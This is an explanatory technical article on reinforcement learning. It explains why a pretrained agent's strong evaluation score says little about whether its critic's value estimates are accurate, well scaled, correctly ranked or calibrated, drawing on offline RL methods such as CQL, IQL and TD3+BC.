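# Why a well-performing pretrained agent can still have unreliable value estimates

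## What is a value function, and what is it used for after pretraining?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. Many agents have both a trained policy, which chooses actions, and a trained value function, which predicts how much reward will follow. Developers can first train both parts on stored data (pretraining), then deploy the agent or let it continue learning from its own experience. Before doing either, they usually test the policy. A good test result doesn't establish that the value function's predictions are accurate, and some later uses of the agent depend on those predictions.

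### States, rewards and returns

An agent acts in discrete time steps. At each step it receives a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a cup in front of it, and chooses an action a, such as a movement of the gripper. The environment then produces a reward r and a next state s′. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, formalises this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state.

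The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, discounted this way.

Suppose the robot arm needs three steps to put the cup on a shelf. The first two movements each give a reward of −1, and the final placement gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. From the second step it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and from the third it is 10.

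Real environments and policies involve chance, so a value function predicts the return on average. It comes in two forms:

V(s) = the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π

Q(s, a) = the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose in s. Both quantities depend on the policy. A cup in the same position has a high value under a skilled policy and a low one under a clumsy one, so a prediction can be right for one policy and wrong for the other.

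### How the critic and the actor train together

One way to learn values is to run the policy to the end many times and average the returns. Most of the methods discussed below instead use bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate toward a target that contains another value estimate. Bootstrapping relies on a recursive relationship between returns. In the example above, the return from the first step equals the first reward plus the discounted return from the second step (−1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2). In general, Q(s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there.

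Temporal-difference learning turns this equation into an update. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm computes a target

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy at s′

and adjusts the value function to shrink the squared gap (y − Q(s, a))². The bar on Q̄ marks a target network, a copy of the value function that lags behind the one in training. As *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains, the frozen copy keeps the target fixed while the network learns.

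In the cup example, suppose the current estimates are 5 for the first movement and 8 for the second. The target for the first is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so its estimate correctly moves up from 5. If the estimate for the second movement were mistakenly 18, the target would be −1 + 0.9 × 18 = 15.2, and the first estimate would move toward a value higher than the agent could ever earn in this task. Only the −1 comes from data, and the 18 is the value function's own earlier output, so an error at one state also causes errors in the estimates for the states that lead to it.

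In an actor-critic method, the value function (the critic) trains alongside the policy (the actor). The generic version that Levine and colleagues describe alternates between updating the two. The critic first takes some steps toward its temporal-difference targets for the current policy. The algorithm then samples actions from the policy in a batch of recorded states and computes each action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities, the algorithm shifts that action in the direction that raises its Q-value. In both cases, the actor learns which actions are good only from the critic.

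When the agent can interact with its environment, this loop helps correct overestimates. If the critic overrates an action, the policy moves toward it, the agent tries it, and training on the lower-than-expected reward reduces the estimate.

### Why stored data is harder to learn from

Offline training removes that check. The algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions, collected earlier by some behaviour policy (such as human operators or an older controller), and the agent does not act until training is over. Levine and colleagues suggest that this may be the only acceptable approach in medical treatment, since nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients. The difficulty, they write, is that to do better than the behaviour in the data, the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if different actions had been taken.

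Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this goes wrong. The critic learns only from actions in the dataset, but its targets contain Q̄(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the policy under training and may not appear in the data. The network still outputs a value for such an action. For example, if the operators always lifted the cup slowly, the critic has to extrapolate a value for flinging it at the shelf. Some of these values will be too high. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high values, it tends to choose the overvalued ones, and bootstrapping then carries the errors into the values of earlier states. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the critic's mistakes on such actions extrapolation error. During training, the problem concerns only actions, because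 every state in a target comes from the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the policy runs.

Three remedies recur throughout the literature on pretrained agents, and they leave behind rather different critics.

Kumar and colleagues' **conservative Q-learning (CQL)** adds a penalty to the critic's temporal-difference loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the dataset's actions). Minimising it lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the data do not support, and raises the values of actions in the data. If α is large enough and the assumptions of their analysis hold, the critic's expected value for the policy lies below the policy's true value. This guarantee covers the average, not each action, so the critic may still overrate actions that are common in the data. It also does not limit how far below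 the truth the values may fall.

**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)**, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never uses the critic to evaluate an action outside the dataset. It trains a separate V(s) on the Q-values of recorded actions, using a squared error weighted by τ when Q(s, a) exceeds V(s) and by 1 − τ otherwise. At τ = 0.9, errors where Q(s, a) is higher count nine times as much, which moves V(s) toward the value of the best recorded actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that τ = 0.5 gives the average over recorded actions, values near 1 approach the maximum, and 0.7 is a compromise that allows for noise in limited data. The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), which doesn't include a next action. The policy is trained to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(β(Q(s,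 a) − V(s))), where β sets how strongly the method favours high-value actions. The policy has no influence on the critic's training, so nothing in the procedure forces the critic's values to match the returns that this policy will earn.

**TD3+BC** makes the smallest change. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm designed for agents that can interact with their environment, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu changed the actor's objective from Q(s, π(s)) to λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance between seeking value and copying the data. The only other change they made was to normalise the states. The critic has no pessimism term, but a policy that stays near the data protects it indirectly by keeping the next actions in the critic's targets near the data too.

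### What becomes of the critic

After pretraining, the critic may go unused, or it may guide further training, rank candidate actions, support planning, or serve as a warning signal. Some of these uses depend on the amount of reward it predicts, while others depend only on how it ranks the options.

The simplest option is to discard the critic. A policy trained by TD3+BC maps a state to an action without using Q, so a team that deploys the policy and stops training no longer needs the critic. A team can also discard the critic and continue training. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared training a pretrained policy with a randomly initialized critic and with a pretrained one on six simulated robot tasks. Errors in a discarded critic can do no new harm, although in an actor-critic method they have already influenced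 the policy.

More often, the critic is kept to guide fine-tuning, in which the agent continues training on its own new experience. The absolute Q-values then matter, but only through the critic's update. The actor's update uses differences between actions in the same state, so adding 100 to every Q-value in that state would leave it unchanged. The critic's targets, however, add newly observed rewards to old estimates. If those estimates are on the wrong scale, the first rounds of fine-tuning mix two incompatible sets of numbers. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a drop in performance when fine-tuning begins.

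A critic can also rank candidate actions while the agent operates. The policy proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. Fujimoto and Gu point out that CQL's published implementation did this during evaluation. Dong and colleagues used an algorithm that samples a batch of actions from the pretrained policy, adds a slightly edited version of each, and picks the highest-valued action from the whole set. The choice depends only on how the critic orders the actions. For example, if two actions have true returns of 8 and 6, a critic that scores them 2 and 1 still selects the better one, while a much more accurate critic that scores them 7 and 7.5 selects the worse one.

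Planning places a stricter requirement on the value function. A planner uses a model of the environment to look a few steps ahead and adds up the rewards it expects along the way. It then adds γᵏV for the state it reaches after k steps, as an estimate of all later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) lists AlphaZero, which plays two-player games, and MuZero, which learns its own model, among the systems that plan by tree search. Because the planner adds V to rewards, the two must be in the same units. If the critic's values are all ten times too small, the planner gives too little weight to rewards beyond its look-ahead. If the values are all off by the same amount, the error cancels when the planner compares plans of the same length. It doesn't cancel when one plan finishes the task within the look-ahead and another doesn't, because only the unfinished plan's total includes V.

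The remaining use of a value function is as a signal of risk or failure. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with γ close to 1, V(s) is roughly the probability that the policy will succeed from state s. An operator could have the robot stop and call for help whenever V falls below 0.2. That rule makes sense only if states with a predicted value of 0.2 lead to success about a fifth of the time. This property is called calibration, and it has several formal versions. An operator who only wants to review the least promising tenth of all runs needs just a correct ranking of states. A critic may rank the actions within each state correctly and still rank the states badly, or the reverse.

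### What the usual score measures

The standard evaluation score is the average return, or the share of successes, over a fixed set of test episodes. It is calculated from the rewards the agent collected, not from the critic's predictions. If the policy acts without the critic, replacing all of those predictions with zero would not change the score. If the critic ranks candidate actions during the test, the score also depends on how its predictions order those actions, but not on their exact values.

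The average score over evaluation episodes is a coarse measure of the policy. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten evaluation episodes with the mean and found large gaps for every offline method they tested, whereas the gaps were typically small for TD3 trained with interaction. They questioned reporting only the final policy's mean. The average can also provide no information about the critic's accuracy. Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained agents with four offline methods, including CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, on a simulated task of picking up and placing an object from camera images. All four reached a similar normalised score of about 0.5, but CQL's Q-values, averaged over the dataset, were far below the true returns.

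## Why can an agent score well when its value estimates are wrong?

The evaluation score counts only the rewards the agent collects, so a critic can affect it only through the actions the agent takes. A policy only has to pick one action in each state, but a critic assigns a value to every action in every state, so many different critics are compatible with any given score.

Suppose an agent faces a single decision between three actions with true returns of 10, 8 and 2, and always takes the one with the highest estimated return.

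| | First action | Second action | Third action | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 8 | 2 | |
| Critic A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Critic B | −40 | −42 | −48 | 50 |
| Critic C | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

All three critics rank the first action highest, so all three agents choose it and score 10. Critic A's estimates are all correct. Critic B ranks the actions correctly but predicts a heavy loss for the first, which earns 10. Critic C is right about the first action but ranks the other two in the wrong order. If something blocked the first action, the agents with critics A and B would take the second action and earn 8, while the agent with critic C would earn 2. An operator who stops the robot whenever the predicted return is negative would stop the agent with critic B every time.

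### Shifted or stretched values

Critic B is critic A minus 50. More generally, suppose the critic's estimates have the form

Q̂(s, a) = c(s) × Q(s, a) + b(s), with c(s) > 0

where Q(s, a) is the true value. The offset b(s) is the same for every action in a state and the factor c(s) is positive, so the actions keep their order. Both numbers can change from state to state. A critic could be 50 too low in one state and 300 too high in the next, and an agent that takes the top-valued action would still behave perfectly.

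Stretching the values can change how some agents behave. IQL weights the actions it imitates by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β. The policy concentrates more on high-valued actions, and its score may change. Adding a constant to both Q and V still makes no difference.

Large value errors and high scores do occur together. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) makes the critics in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns by interacting with its environment, more pessimistic. It measures their error by restoring a simulator to sampled states, running the policy from there, and comparing the discounted return with the critic's prediction. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, the modified method had the largest average error of the five methods compared,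 but also the highest return, about 7,170 against 6,090 for the runner-up. Its critic almost never overestimated, so nearly all of the error was underestimation.

Roditis and colleagues point out that an offset shared by all actions would produce this combination, although they didn't measure whether the errors had that form. Some of the gap may also arise because SAC trains its critic on rewards plus a bonus for random behaviour, whereas the measured return contains only rewards. On Walker2d, another of their four tasks, their method again had the largest error, but several rivals had smaller errors and higher returns. A large error therefore didn't reliably indicate either a high or a low score.

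### States the test never reaches

If every test episode starts with the cup upright and the robot never knocks it over, the score doesn't measure how accurate the agent's value estimates are for states where the cup lies on its side. Those estimates could be far too high, far too low or in the wrong order.

The critic itself may cause the agent to avoid some states. If the critic underestimates the value of one route, the policy learns to take another, and the agent then collects no experience that could correct the mistake. The agent can still score well if the other route is nearly as fast.

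*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which neglected states later hurt performance. The experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO) in a small four-room maze. PPO repeatedly collects fresh experience and makes limited changes to the policy. By the 60th iteration, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, although the optimal route runs through it. Around the 80th iteration, performance suddenly collapsed, which the paper attributes to the value network generalising wrongly from one part of the maze to another. A test shortly before the collapse would have recorded only PPO's earlier, higher return. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated values less and eventually found the route through the bottom room.

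### Actions the policy never takes

Even in states the agent visits constantly, its score depends only on the return of the action it takes. Critic C's estimates are wrong for the other two actions, so running more test episodes would not reveal the errors as long as the agent keeps choosing the first.

An agent's score is more likely to reveal overestimates than underestimates. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, a large enough overestimate will make it take the overestimated action, and the score will reflect that action's true value. If critic C had assigned 11 to the third action, the agent would have taken it and scored 2. But however much a critic underestimates a rejected action, the agent still won't take it, so the score won't reveal the action's true value. Pessimistic training lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions, so it tends to produce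 this second kind of error.

The training data can make the problem worse. Dong and colleagues observed that a single pretrained policy tends to produce a narrow range of actions in each state. A critic trained only on that policy's behaviour has almost no data on other actions, so its Q-values collapse towards V and it assigns nearly the same value to every action. In the example, this critic would assign about 10 to all three actions and be useless for choosing between them, but a separately trained policy that takes the first action would still score 10.

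In another experiment, they trained a policy to a success rate of nearly 100% and trained its critic until the critic stopped changing. They then took a second policy, which had reached 100% through reinforcement learning, and measured how often each policy's critic preferred the second policy's actions. The two critics' preferences were close but not identical. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because each critic predicts the returns of a different policy, but it does mean that near-perfect success didn't determine how the critic should compare actions.

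### Success that comes from the data

Many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the policy may be good because the data are good. If IQL's critic learned nothing useful and Q equalled V everywhere, the weight on every recorded action would be exp(0) = 1, and the method would reduce to plain behaviour cloning. In TD3+BC, a critic that gives all actions in a state the same value contributes nothing to the actor's update, which leaves only the imitation term. With recordings of an expert, either method could produce a policy about as good as the expert even with a useless critic.

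In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much offline agents depend on reward information. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, trained agents on the altered data, and scored the policies on the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. On expert recordings of halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, all five could reach expert-level scores with the wrong rewards. A critic trained on negated rewards learns to predict roughly the opposite of the true return, so these scores could not have come from accurate value estimates.

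Imitation doesn't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. In hopper, a task where a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, a pessimistic actor-critic method called ATAC often outperformed behaviour cloning even with wrong rewards, and sometimes did better than it did with the true rewards. They attribute this to how the data were collected. A fall ended the recording, so longer recordings usually had higher returns. A pessimistic method assigns low values to whatever lies outside the data, which pushes the policy to stay where the recordings continue, and in hopper that means staying upright. The critic therefore helped by providing information about where the data were rather than about the reward.

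The effect was weaker when the data lacked this pattern. All halfcheetah recordings have the same length, and outside the expert data, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behaviour cloning or the controllers that produced the data. Wrong rewards also generally lowered scores on hopper and walker2d datasets that mixed the behaviour of several controllers, because an agent could stay within the data while behaving either well or badly.

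Li and colleagues suggest training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. If the score barely changes, the original result is weak evidence that the algorithm learned to maximise return.

### Accurate values guarantee a good policy, but the converse fails

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that every estimate lies within ε of Q*, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Compared with the optimal policy, it loses at most

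2ε / (1 − γ)

The first step of the proof bounds the loss from one decision. In the worst case, the critic underestimates the best action by ε and overestimates another by ε, so the agent can prefer the other action only if its true value is at most 2ε lower. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a version of this result in which the loss is zero wherever the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin. The second step adds up the losses over time. The agent may lose up to 2ε at every time step, and discounting multiplies the loss at time step t by γ^t, so the total is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

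This guarantee can be weak. If the reward is at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An error of only 0.1 in the estimates then allows a loss of 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20, a fifth of the maximum.

There is no guarantee in the other direction, because a perfect score puts no limit on ε. The three-action example has only one decision, so the bound on the loss is 2ε, which is 0 for critic A, 12 for critic C and 100 for critic B. The actual loss is 0 with all three. Subtracting another million from critic B's estimates would raise ε by a million and leave the score at 10.

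Whether an error changes the agent's choice depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The gap in the example is 2, so the agent will choose the first action if all of its critic's errors are smaller than 1. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that when few states in a task have small gaps, the estimates can be quite inaccurate in much of the state space without changing the policy.

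When two actions are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one barely reduces the agent's return. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noisy estimates mainly hurt the policy when the gap between action values is about as large as the noise. It makes an exception for bootstrapping, which can carry errors from one state to another, so a clearly worse action may look optimal if it leads to a region where the values are badly biased.

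Making the values less accurate on purpose can even help. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the bootstrapped update to widen the gaps between the value of the best action and the values of the others, while preserving an optimal choice of action. The resulting numbers were no longer the classical Q-values, but agents performed significantly better in the experiments.

### Inaccurate critics in successful agents

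*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) shows that agents trained with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, can succeed even when their value networks are inaccurate. The networks fitted their training targets but were about 50% off the true values on held-out state-action pairs. They were still useful, since agents trained without one did almost ten times worse.

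These findings are compatible because of how policy-gradient methods use the critic. The agent runs its policy, observes the return after each action, and subtracts V(s) before deciding whether to make the action more likely. V(s) is the same for every action in the state, so subtracting it does not change the average direction of the update. It reduces the noise, and even a rough estimate can do that. (The argument is exact only when the agent uses full observed returns. PPO usually mixes in bootstrapped estimates, so errors in the critic can also bias the update.)

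*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyses this in simple one-decision problems where a single policy trains in several environments at once. Training with no baseline, one baseline value shared by all environments, or a separate value for each environment gives the same average update for a given policy and leads to the same optimal policy, but the learning paths can differ sharply. The paper also reports experiments on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. There, giving the critic, but not the policy, the identity of the environment each experience came from raised the normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8%.

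*Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also reports that better critics produce better policies. It started from the finding that value networks fit returns poorly. Its method periodically makes randomly altered copies of the value network and keeps the version with the lowest prediction error on recorded experience. This led to higher returns and faster learning on simulated control tasks, with 25 runs per method.

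Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, make the stronger claim that the accuracy of the value function is the main factor in how well policy-gradient methods perform. They took the most basic of these methods, which normally does much worse than PPO, and increased the number of updates to the value network in each iteration. With 50 or more updates, it roughly matched PPO on three simulated control tasks and outperformed it on two harder ones, while the value error shrank until it fluctuated around zero.

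This is good evidence that the critic's quality matters during training, since the policy improved when the experiment changed how thoroughly the critic was trained. It is much weaker evidence that a high-scoring agent has an accurate critic. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the observed return and the critic's prediction at the start of each episode. Positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, and the measure doesn't cover later states or actions the agent rejected. Critic C would score perfectly on this test, because its estimate for the action the agent takes is exactly right.

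An actor's update uses only the differences between the critic's values for different actions, so adding the same constant to every value leaves the update unchanged. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) quotes an objection to the idea that a policy and its critic can differ in quality: "an actor can only be as good as allowed by its critic". The objection has some force when the actor learns only from the critic. However, the same paper notes that a low temporal-difference error doesn't guarantee a critic that guides the policy well. The objection therefore supports a link between the score and the critic's local comparisons of actions, but doesn't establish whether the critic's predictions are accurate.

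### What a good score does establish

A good score is evidence about the critic when the agent uses the critic to choose among many candidate actions. Suppose the agent makes five decisions per episode, each among ten candidates, only one of which avoids failure. If the critic ranked the candidates at random, the agent would succeed in one episode out of 100,000. A success rate of 98% would show that the critic nearly always ranks the right candidate first in the states where these decisions arise.

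An exact relationship makes this more precise. The amount by which a policy falls short of the optimal return equals the expected, discounted sum of what its individual choices cost:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))]

Here s₀ is the starting state, V* is the optimal value, and the average is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows its policy π. No choice can be better than optimal, so every term is zero or positive and mistakes can't cancel out. Suppose a task gives an undiscounted reward of 1 for success, and the agent's true success rate is 98%. Its mistakes then lose at most 0.02 of reward per episode on average. A mistake that lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points loses 0.5, so mistakes that large can happen at most once every 25 episodes on average.

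A high score is evidence that the critic's first choice is usually good, but it reveals little about the rest of the critic's ranking. If the critic puts the right one of ten candidate actions first, the other nine can still be in any of 362,880 orders. The critic must rarely rank a much worse candidate first, because the agent would take that action and its score would drop. But the score depends mostly on the states the agent visits often, so a terrible choice in a state that comes up once in 10,000 episodes hardly affects it.

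For a high score to support the critic, the candidate actions also need to differ in quality. If a pretrained policy proposes ten actions that would all succeed, choosing among them at random would earn the same score. So only the difference between the agent's normal score and its score when it picks a candidate at random can count as evidence for the critic.

When an agent acts without its critic, a good score is less direct evidence that its value estimates are accurate. If the policy clearly outperforms behaviour cloning on the same data, the rest of the training process must have helped. But the hopper results show that the improvement may come from a tendency to stay within the data, without accurate reward prediction.

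Even strong evidence about the critic's ranking applies only to the actions the critic compared. Raising the number of candidates from ten to a thousand gives the critic many more chances to overrate a bad action, and fine-tuning changes which actions the policy proposes. The earlier score doesn't measure how the critic would rank those new actions.

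## What would it mean for value estimates to be reliable?

A critic's estimates can be reliable in several senses. They may be close to the true returns, on the right scale, in the right order, correct on average, or stable when training continues. A critic can have one of these properties without the others, and whether it has each one depends on which policy's returns the estimates are supposed to predict.

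### Value error

For a policy π, the value error at a state and action is

e(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)

where Q̂ is the critic's estimate and Q^π is the true expected return. The bias is the average of these errors, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of e². Suppose one critic is 3 too high in half of all cases and 3 too low in the other half, while another is 3 too high everywhere. Both have an RMSE of 3, but the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of 3.

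*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also reports the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much they vary. The three numbers are related by RMSE² = bias² + standard deviation². Chen and colleagues argue that the standard deviation matters as much as the bias, because an error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices.

They tested this on the Ant walking task with 20 critic updates per environment step. Ordinary SAC had very uneven errors and performed poorly. Their own method trains ten critics and builds each target from the lower of two randomly chosen ones. Its estimates were too low by a small, nearly uniform amount, and it learned much faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unevenness, since SAC's average bias also fluctuated during training. They also measured errors only on states and actions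 that the current policy visited, which leaves out mistakes about actions it rejected.

Even when a critic's estimates have zero bias on average, the highest of them can be too high, which matters when an algorithm picks out the highest estimate. Suppose three actions are all worth 10 and the critic's estimates are 12, 9 and 9. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate is 2 too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves more generally that if m actions are equally good and the errors average zero but have a mean squared size of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example C is 2, so the minimum is 1. An algorithm that bootstraps from the highest estimate then passes this excess on to earlier states.

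### Scale

To check a critic's scale, one can fit a straight line that predicts the true return from the estimate:

true return ≈ intercept + slope × estimate

The scale is right if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Individual estimates can still be far off, because this condition only rules out errors that follow a straight-line pattern.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways a critic can be informative but wrongly scaled. One is stopping training too early. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.985, the true value is about 66.7, but four rounds of bootstrapping from an initial estimate of zero only reach 3.9. In one of their simulations, a critic stopped after four rounds produced values that were too small but still contained useful information about the order of states. Another cause is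 a change in rewards after training, which they simulated by multiplying each reward by 1.5 and adding 2. This stretches and shifts all the true values without changing their order, so a critic trained on the old rewards may still rank states well.

Whether a method's values look too high or too low can depend on where they are measured. Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's values were far too low on average over the dataset. In *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the trained policies with added noise and calculated the relative error, (estimated value − true value) / true value, for the resulting states and actions. They then subtracted the relative error of SAC trained with interaction. By this measure, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated, while EDAC, which uses a pessimistic ensemble of critics, underestimated.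 The two findings are compatible because the studies used different tasks and test points, and a positive figure in the second study only means that a method's relative error was higher than SAC's.

### Ranking accuracy

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two orderings agree. For every pair of items, one checks whether the critic puts them in the same order as their true returns:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

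If there are no ties, τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0.5 when 75% of pairs are in the right order. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) applies the same measure to learned reward functions. In the earlier example, three actions had true returns of 10, 8 and 2, and critic C estimated them at 10, 2 and 8. It ordered two of the three pairs correctly, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Critic B's estimates of −40, −42 and −48 have a τ of 1. The measure ignores the size of mistakes, so swapping two actions worth 10 and 9.99 lowers τ as much as swapping two worth 10 and 2.

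A τ score is hard to interpret without knowing which items the critic ranked. Zhang and colleagues ran each pretrained policy, used a sliding window to group state-action pairs within each episode, calculated τ for each group, and averaged the results. CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC had much lower scores than SAC, although the policies performed about equally well. Because the pairs in each group come from different moments in an episode, a low score doesn't directly show that the critic would rank the wrong action highest in any one state.

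Dong and colleagues measured what they call preference accuracy, which is how often critics preferred a successful agent's action to the pretrained policy's action in the same state. Comparing actions this way is closer to what an agent needs to choose between them, but the measure assumes that the successful agent's action is better. If both actions would succeed, preferring the pretrained policy's isn't a mistake.

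Ranking scores also depend on how hard the comparisons are, so a high score may simply mean that the worse actions were easy to spot. *RankQ* (2026) measured how often critics ranked successful actions above four kinds of altered action on a cube-stacking task. CQL and Cal-QL, Nakamoto and colleagues' modification of CQL, did about as well as the paper's own method when the altered actions were random or very noisy, but worse when they were only slightly noisy or had been permuted.

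If an agent only needs to rank its actions, its scores don't have to estimate return. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019), for example, trains scores only to order the actions.

### Two definitions of calibration

In the ordinary sense, a critic is calibrated if states with a predicted return of v have an average return of v. Reinforcement learning papers also use the word for other properties. Dong and colleagues, for example, expect a calibrated critic to rank the better policy's actions higher.

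Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if, for every state s in the dataset,

average of Q̂(s, a) over actions from π ≥ V^μ(s)

Here π is the policy whose values the critic estimates, and V^μ(s) is the true value of the reference policy. The definition sets only a lower limit on the estimate. Suppose the reference policy's true value in some state is 5 and the pretrained policy's is 8. An estimate of 4 doesn't meet the definition, but 5, 8 and 1,000 all do. Pessimistic training has to provide the upper limit, by trying to keep the estimate below 8.

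The floor protects the policy when fine-tuning begins. If the critic valued the pretrained policy at 1, a new action that earns 3 would look like an improvement, although it is much worse than what the policy already does. An estimate of at least 5 would prevent this mistake. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy as the reference because they can get its value from recorded returns without bootstrapping. If that policy is poor, the floor is low and gives little protection.

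Van der Laan and Kallus use a different definition, Bellman calibration. A value function v̂ satisfies it if

v̂(s) = E_π[R + γv̂(S′) | v̂(S) = v̂(s)]

This criterion requires that, among all states with the same predicted value, the average Bellman target equal that prediction. A state's Bellman target is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The average assumes that actions come from the policy π, so data from another policy need a correction.

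Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success, and discounting is negligible. State A leads to success 20% of the time and state B 80% of the time. The two states are equally common and one step from the end, and the critic predicts 0.5 for each. Their average target is also 0.5, so the critic is Bellman calibrated, but it is wrong by 0.3 in both states. The true value function is always Bellman calibrated, but many inaccurate ones are too.

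Neither definition implies the other. If the behaviour policy succeeds 60% of the time from state B, the estimate of 0.5 falls below Nakamoto and colleagues' floor. Conversely, a critic that predicts 1,000 everywhere stays above the floor but isn't Bellman calibrated in this task.

Bellman calibration can also differ from calibration against actual returns, because its targets contain the critic's own predictions. Suppose a third state, X, always leads to A, and the critic predicts 0.5 there too. X's target is the critic's prediction for A, also 0.5. If the agent visits all three states equally often, the average target is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5, so the critic is still Bellman calibrated. But the agent succeeds from X only 20% of the time, so its average success rate across the three states is 0.4. An operator who read 0.5 as a probability of success would be too optimistic on average.

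### Why a calibrated critic can be uninformative

The simplest uninformative critic predicts the same value everywhere, so it can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. If the average reward is 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, a constant prediction of 10 is still Bellman calibrated, since 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that separates this problem from miscalibration:

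RMSE ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error)

States are grouped by predicted value. The calibration error is the root mean squared gap between each prediction and the average Bellman target for its group. The refinement error is the RMSE of the best predictor that uses only the critic's output. C measures how far the distribution of states across these groups drifts from the data as the policy runs. It equals 1 if the distribution stays the same, and it must be finite for the bound to apply.

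If a critic is exactly 50 too high everywhere, with γ = 0.99 and C = 1, its calibration error is only 0.5, because adding 50 to every prediction adds 49.5 to every target. The refinement error is 0, because subtracting 50 would recover the true values. The bound is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which equals the critic's RMSE. A small calibration error can therefore accompany a large value error when γ is close to 1. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) warn more generally that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to value error.

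For the constant critic, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is the standard deviation of the true values. Relabelling its output can't help, because the output contains no information about the state. But a low refinement error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A critic that outputs the negative of every true value has a refinement error of 0, since flipping the signs would fix it, but an agent that trusted its ranking would choose the worst option.

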